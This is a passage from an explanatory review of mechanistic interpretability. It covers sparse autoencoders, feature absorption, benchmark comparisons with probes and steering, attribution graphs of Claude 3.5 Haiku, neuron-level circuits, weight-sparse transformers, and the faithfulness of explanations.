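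The demonstration showed that an SAE could find a direction with a large, recognizable effect in a commercial model without anyone specifying the concept in advance, but it did not show that the direction's label was accurate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Successful steering does not answer this objection, because steering produces strong activations, and the label was based on the strongest ones.

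### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. One way to judge the error is to feed the reconstruction to the rest of the model and see how much worse its predictions get. In Bricken and colleagues' model, this raised the loss 21 percent as much as deleting the layer's activations altogether when the SAE had 4,096 latents, and 5.5 percent as much when it had 131,072. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into such figures, because they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more latents than the last.

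Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Increasing the number of latents 64-fold, from 768 to 49,152, reduced the squared error by only a little over half, from 2.72 to 1.21.

In experiments, researchers often add the error back to the reconstruction, as in the steering formula, so that inserting the SAE doesn't itself change the model's output. But the unexplained part of the activation then still influences the output without appearing in the list of active latents. An explanation in terms of latents can therefore look complete even when the output depends heavily on the error.

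### One concept, several dictionaries

The number of latents also affects which concepts the SAE finds. Bricken and colleagues found one latent that covered all base64 text in a 512-latent dictionary, three base64 latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary, and many more in a 16,384-latent dictionary. They called this feature splitting.

The three base64 latents looked redundant at first, but the differences between them were real. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits, which reflected how the model's text is divided into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so the token after a single-digit token is unlikely to start with a digit. The third fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text. At least the distinction about digits helped the model predict the next token. Feature splitting can therefore reveal detail, but it leaves unclear how many base64 features the model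 has.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. Leask and colleagues tested a related hope, that a large enough SAE would find units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured how the reconstruction error changed. A latent that lowered the error added information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raised it repeated information the smaller SAE already captured.

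Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". So part of a small SAE's error comes from missing some concepts altogether, which is more serious than getting a concept's direction slightly wrong.

Larger SAEs sometimes combine concepts instead of separating them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two. With nine latents, it can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards sparsity and therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" is a less basic unit than "blue" or "square".

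To look for such combinations in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, fame, Germany and words beginning with E. A language model given the labels of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something that its parts do not. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. They studied two fairly small language models and no very large SAEs, but the argument about blue squares does not depend on size.

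Even so, the latents aren't arbitrary. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different combinations of the 16 most active latents for each prompt and checked how well the latents' separate effects added up to their joint effect. For subject–verb agreement in the open model Mistral-7B, simple addition left about 2 percent of the variation in the output unexplained, compared with 12 percent when they divided the same part of the activation along random axes. The SAE's axes did better in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Accounting for interactions between pairs of latents also improved the predictions in all 18, so adding up individual effects gives a good approximation but leaves out these interactions.

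### Why sparsity causes absorption

A more troublesome failure affects latents that appear to have a clear meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B in which one latent was active on words that start with S. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate latent for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter.

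The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. Let "starts with S" be the direction $(1, 0)$ and let the rest of what distinguishes "short" be $(0, 1)$. Since "short" always starts with S, its activation is $(1, 1)$. An SAE with a latent for each direction rebuilds it by setting both to 1, and the penalty is 2, multiplied by $\lambda$. But the SAE could give its "short" latent the merged direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. That latent alone, at a value of $\sqrt{2}$, rebuilds the activation exactly:

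$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (1, 1), \qquad \text{penalty } \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

The reconstruction is perfect both times, so the cheaper arrangement wins. It works only if the general latent is inactive on "short" and still active on other S words. An encoder direction of $(1, -1)$ achieves this, because it gives 1 for $(1, 0)$ and 0 for $(1, 1)$. The merger does no harm elsewhere, since "short" never occurs without its S. (Chanin and colleagues' own proof does not rescale the merged direction to length one, so there the penalty falls from 2 to 1.)

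Penalizing the number of active latents instead of their strength wouldn't remove the incentive for absorption, because the merged arrangement uses one latent where the separate one uses two. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs.

They also confirmed the cause in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged those two in the way just described and still recovered the other two. An SAE can therefore fail to find features that are perfectly linear and sparse if they form a hierarchy, as concepts often do (every poodle is a dog, for example).

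In Gemma, the "short" latent's direction had a "starts with S" component only about a fifth as large as the general latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

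Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases in which the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent takes its place. This matters for safety work because a latent for deception could activate correctly on every example a researcher checks and still be inactive on some kinds of deception.

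### Against simple baselines

If SAEs find a model's concepts, they ought to help with practical tasks. One such task is detection, usually done with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. But researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

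Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tried them on kinds of jailbreak (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) that were not in the probes' training data. Ordinary linear probes did very well, and SAE-based probes did worse. As a result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. That December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the team's wider move away from complete reverse engineering.

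A poor result on one task might not be representative, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs in conditions that should suit them, such as very little training data or many wrong labels. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of standard methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team, argues that low reconstruction error is poor evidence of progress unless SAEs also do better at something useful.

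*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from existing labels of SAE latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For detection, each method had to distinguish passages containing the concept from other passages, some of which used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

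| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is the simple averaging method that Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction. It needed 144 examples per concept and beat the SAEs at both tasks.

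The last two rows show that bad labels explain much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the examples to choose the latent that best detected the concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is only about as good as counting words. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

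Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in May with *Steering LLMs?*, in which they labelled latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They matched each latent to the tag whose posts it picked out best, favoured latents with a clear effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several of the site's forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still worked better.

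This shows that some latents steer well, but not that SAEs do in general. AxBench tested how well SAEs could steer towards concepts in a given list, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the SAE had a good latent. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench without running LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher too. When Jørgensen and Hansen no longer required latents to have a clear effect on the output, the latents steered nearly as well. Latents that matched a tag well mostly promoted that topic, which suggests that the older labels were a large part of the problem.

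Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend SAEs for controlling models in practice. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" and see its value in checking whether a label is right.

### Exploring transcripts in 2026

People still use SAEs mainly because, unlike probes, difference in means and prompts, they don't require someone to name the concept first. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers find a transcript where a model behaves worryingly, look at which latents are active, and pick out the important ones, such as latents for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then use those latents as probes on other transcripts, or to analyse in more detail how the behaviour came about.

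SAE output is difficult to study because there is so much of it. An SAE works on one token at a time, so if 50 latents are active per token, a 1,000-token reply gives a researcher 50,000 activations to look through. Many of them concern syntax or the choice of a particular word.

Turn-averaged SAEs are meant to reduce this. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversational turn and trained an SAE on the averages. The same reply then has 50 active latents in total. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The researchers examined this exchange with an ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged one, both trained on activations from the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned arithmetic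 and digits, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

The researchers compared the two kinds of latents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. Given a list of active latents, the judge had to identify which of ten turns they came from. It succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95 percent with ordinary ones, which often correspond to a specific word or phrase in the text. When asked which list described the turn more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged one 77 percent of the time. Averaging thus loses detail that would identify a text but keeps more of what an investigator wants to know about it. The results are preliminary, and a judge's preference for a description is not evidence that the latents in it influenced the model's answer.

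## Circuits: how features combine into a computation

Suppose a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a sparse autoencoder shows that latents for Dallas, Texas and capital cities were active. The model may have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. Or it may have produced "Austin" directly from "Dallas" and "capital", with the Texas latent active only because texts about Dallas tend to be about Texas. The list of active latents fits both explanations because it doesn't show which latents influenced which.

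A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. The components can be attention heads, neurons or learned features. To check a proposed circuit, researchers usually set everything outside it to its average activation and measure how much of the behaviour survives. For the prompt "The parents", the behaviour might be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". If $m$ is that difference, the share that survives is

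$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average. If the three differences are 4, 3.6 and 0, the circuit preserves 90 percent of the behaviour. Researchers also run the reverse test, in which they ablate the circuit and keep the rest. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the behaviour should then disappear.

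The best-known early circuit comes from GPT-2 small. In 2022 Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they called indirect object identification. The circuit they found uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to shift attention away from "John", and a last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. When the researchers ablated the copying heads, backup heads did part of the copying instead.

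An attention head is a large unit, and it may do different things on different texts. Once researchers had methods for finding features, they began to build circuits from features instead.

### Building an attribution graph

SAEs are awkward for tracing circuits because each one reconstructs the activation at a single point. If one SAE is placed before a feed-forward layer and another after it, tracing a connection between their features still means going through all the layer's neurons. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input. Each of its features reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back, as a neuron does, but few features are active at once.

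Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. A feature still reads from the stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k.$$

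As with an SAE, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

Replacing all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. This match rate is too low for the replacement to stand in for the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier positions) and the scaling factors used in normalization,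 and freeze both in the replacement. They then add an error term to each layer's output, equal to what the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it is no evidence that the two work the same way. The advantage of freezing is that the only non-linear step left is the activation of each feature. The input to a feature is therefore a plain sum, and each earlier feature's contribution to it is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight:

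$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

In an invented example, a feature that promotes "lait" at the end of "Le chat boit du" receives input from a French feature (activation 2, weight 0.6) and a drinking feature (activation 3, weight 0.5). Multiplying activation by weight gives contributions of 1.2 and 1.5. If an error term contributes −0.4, the total is 2.3. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the replacement model explains them.

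Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the output by multiplying the strengths of the edges along each path to the output and adding up the results. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically shrinks the graph tenfold and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 percent.

A person then groups the remaining features. In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated the three as one unit, which they call a supernode.

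The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the real model, so the last step is to test it there. The researchers usually set each feature in a group to the negative of its original value and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the intervention and much worse many layers later. The tests are also somewhat lenient, because the researchers kept the attention patterns frozen, usually altered several features at once, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

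### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its graph for the Dallas prompt has a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas features to "Austin". According to the graph, the model infers the answer in two steps and also uses a shortcut at the same time.

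Interventions in the real model supported the two-step path. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

The most convincing experiment replaced the middle step. The researchers identified a group of California features from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alone should not have produced this answer, because the prompt still said Dallas. Some similar swaps with places that are not US states worked only with stronger interventions.

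The swap shows that the model can use these features to identify a state and retrieve its capital. It does not measure how much of the original preference for "Austin" came through the Texas features and how much came through the shortcut.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Although Haiku produces one token at a time, it can activate features for possible rhyming words before it starts a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

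When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, which changed the last word only at the line break. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them led to a different transition that suited "habit".

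In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. This shows that the model can write towards a word the experimenters chose. The suppression experiment is better evidence that the model writes towards a word without intervention, because it altered features that were already active. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

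### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their explanations cover only a small part of what the model did.

The largest gap concerns attention. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. For example, when "Aunt" appears again after a sentence about Aunt Sally, a model will predict "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the head attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. Researchers had explained this behaviour in small models years earlier, so here the new method explains less than the earlier work did. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the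 graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but not to anything that explained how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Error terms can hide a computation entirely. One request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

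The graphs also include only active features, but a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain a confident answer about a famous person, a researcher has to know to look for these missing features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown names.

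Longer prompts make the graphs larger, and even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Feature splitting also makes them harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a mechanism that looks the same to a person can involve different features on different prompts.

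Cross-layer transcoders may introduce errors of their own. In *Circuit Tracing*, a graph built with ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version had features only in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it can hide steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The direct edges from Dallas to Austin could in principle come from such a replacement. The Texas step is better supported, because a tendency to remove steps would not add one.

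### When a small change alters the list of features

A further weakness of attribution graphs is that they predict an intervention's effect by assuming that the features active before it stay active. Li (2026) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, so their values are 5, 3 and 0. An intervention in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2. The graph predicts values of 5, 2.8 and 0. But the second feature now scores less than the third and is no longer in the top two, so the actual values are 5, 0 and 2.9.

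This happens often in real SAEs. Li tested publicly available SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two very small open models, and found that setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. The features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change in the next layer's values. For one pair of layers, the standard graph's median error was 74 percent of the size of the true change. Li reduced the error to 12 percent by adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and choosing the top $k$ again.

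However, the corrected graph was worse than the standard one at predicting the model's behaviour. Li tested both on subject–verb agreement by inserting each graph's predicted feature values into the model. The standard graph mispredicted the change in the verb scores by 0.146 on average, and the corrected graph by 0.285. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

This happens because when one feature narrowly displaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps while the model's activation barely moves. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct shifts the opposite way and cancels the jump. Li's test held that part fixed, so the jump was not canceled. Much of the turnover among features therefore comes from the SAE's cutoff and has little to do with what the model computes.

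The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs trained from different random starts. Li could reconstruct 85 percent of one SAE's graph using all of a second SAE's features, but only 47 percent using just the active features kept in the second SAE's graph. Most of the loss involved features slightly below the cutoff.

With ReLU SAEs, whose feature activations increase gradually from zero, the standard graph's median error was only 7.5 percent. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders use JumpReLU, which also makes a feature's activation jump at its threshold. They could therefore have the same weakness, but Li did not test them.

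### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Some of these problems arise because a learned dictionary only approximates the model. Neurons avoid them because they are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) challenges the prevailing assumption that a circuit made of neurons would be too large to be useful.

The researchers looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, which freezes the non-linear steps much as an attribution graph does. With both changes, neurons did at least as well as SAE features. About 200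 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

By contrast, inneratom-ai finds that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. The two counts come from different models and meet different requirements. The 286,000 neurons must keep the model's predictions as a whole nearly intact, whereas the 200 only have to preserve the gap between two forms of a verb while the other neurons stay at their average activations.

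The connections are less manageable than the neurons. When the researchers selected connections as well, they needed roughly 100,000 of them to preserve 80 percent of the behaviour.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of the same model. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups that matched those in Haiku, including Texas, naming a capital and saying "Austin". Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" altered the model's answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name other states' capitals. In most of 50 such questions, a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

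Finding the same intermediate step in a different company's model, without a transcoder, makes it much less likely that the Texas step was an artefact of Anthropic's method. The agreement on the six groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups to look for.

### One circuit for a whole task

An attribution graph explains a model's behavior on one prompt. To learn how the model handles a task in general, researchers can look for connections that hold across many prompts. Most methods estimate the effect of intervening on each component or connection, which takes a lot of compute with the tens of thousands of features in an SAE.

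*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without interventions. It records the model's activations on many examples, then predicts each component's activity from earlier components using a type of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients form the circuit.

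CircuitLasso was tested on 16 small artificial transformers with known circuits and on indirect object identification. On average, its circuits differed from the correct ones by 3.16 connections, compared with 2.98 for the best method based on interventions, but CircuitLasso took a third of the time. Four-fifths of its errors were missed connections.

The drawback is that a regression finds things that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using sentences that linguists had judged for grammaticality. In the resulting circuit, a feature for words ending in "-self" persists through several layers, which is plausible. But the circuit also connects "-self" to hunger and thirst, probably because they often appeared in the same sentences.

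The method did help remove a bias. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were closely linked. They used the regression to find the features that mattered most for the prediction, then removed those related to gender. With activations from Pythia-70M, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 90.5 percent. An intervention-based method reached 88.5 percent but took seven times as long. The experiment used features from a single layer, so it provides little evidence about whether the connections between layers were right.

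### Annotating graphs automatically

By August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode had published a joint review of circuit tracing. Lin (2025) announced it in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, along with new tools for building graphs of open models on the website Neuronpedia. Anyone could now make a graph, but a researcher still needed one to two hours to group and label its features.

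Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini for this. The model first describes each feature from examples of text that activate it and the tokens the feature promotes. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups that add little. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

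They tried this on 100 questions like the Dallas one, using graphs of Google's Gemma-2-2B. In 97 cases the language model produced a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. These questions are a fairly easy test, because the intermediate step is known and has an obvious name. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. The method also groups features by meaning alone, ignoring where they are in the model and how they influence each other.

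Cheap annotation lets researchers search for mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another model pick out the ten most interesting, and judged two of these worth presenting. One snippet describes a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continues with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the snippet never mentions water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, since its longer continuation is "Fork of the Flathead River". But "North Fork" is a common river name, so these features could help predict "Fork" without any planning.

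### Training a model to have small circuits

All these methods start from a model that wasn't trained to be understandable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and is less able to mix unrelated things.

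The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task was preserved when only its circuit was kept, and fell severely when only the circuit was removed.

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model writes. The circuit explains where the head attends and why, which an attribution graph with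 frozen attention can't do.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than one bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close it with a single bracket. Predicting this unfamiliar failure is a harder test of the explanation than accounting for behaviour researchers had already seen. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability.

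With the total number of weights held fixed, making more of them zero worsens the model's predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that these models will ever match the most capable ones.

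Small circuits for selected tasks also don't guarantee that the rest of the model is understandable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule counted as good if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 percent.

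In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15 percent of the sampled non-zero weights reliably had such a rule, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M. Those two models differ in many ways, but with the same architecture and training data, the figures were still 9.6 percent for a sparse model and 1.5 percent for an ordinary one. Sparsity helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description. Even when a weight has a rule, the rule describes when the weight matters and only begins to explain what it does.

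Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to explain ordinary dense ones. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Training rewards the pair for giving the same output when each runs part of the computation. The sparse model then serves as a replacement model, as a transcoder does, and researchers would again have to check that it reaches its answers the same way the dense model does.

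## When an explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. The two-step explanation of "Austin", from Dallas to Texas to its capital, is plausible, because a person might reason the same way. It also has predictive accuracy, because it predicts "Sacramento" for Oakland. But a model that had memorised a capital for every city would give the same answers, and the explanation would be unfaithful to that model. A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. If Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses the shortcut in its attribution graph, the two-step explanation leaves that shortcut out.

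Circuit researchers often use "faithful" in a weaker sense, for a circuit that reproduces the model's output when everything else is ablated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. For example, suppose a network turns 3 into 8 by adding 1 and then doubling. Someone who thinks it doubles first and then adds 2 will predict the right output for every number, but will expect an intermediate value of 6 where the network has 4.

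They define an explanation as faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the model's activations there. An explanation can therefore be more or less faithful, and can be faithful on some inputs but not others. The definition also requires the explanation to be detailed enough to run like a computer program. "Texas features promote Austin" would need more detail before it could be compared with the model's activations.

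### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token, and not the surrounding system of prompts, sampling rules and tools. An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist in the network, so a fiction that helps people guess the output does not qualify. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces how each step from input to output produces the next, which a correlation or a statement of what a component is for does not do. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it.

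Few published explanations of language models would pass a strict test of faithfulness. Attribution graphs, for instance, have a gap wherever there is an error term or a frozen attention pattern. Because the requirement applies only to the model, even a successful explanation may not cover everything an AI agent does when it searches the web and consults other models.

Even a perfect interpretability method would be of little use if models relied mostly on concepts that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that models don't, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that people could understand everything important to a model's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools, while the weak form holds that they could understand most of it. The conjecture applies only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class",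 which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define, and they offer no argument that it is true. It is also hard to see what would falsify it in its current form. Grandmasters have learned some unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, but a few concepts from chess are weak evidence about most of what a language model uses.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods have all produced plausible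 explanations of networks with random weights.

The evidence on SAEs comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each token's embedding in the trained models with random noise, drawn afresh each time the token appeared.

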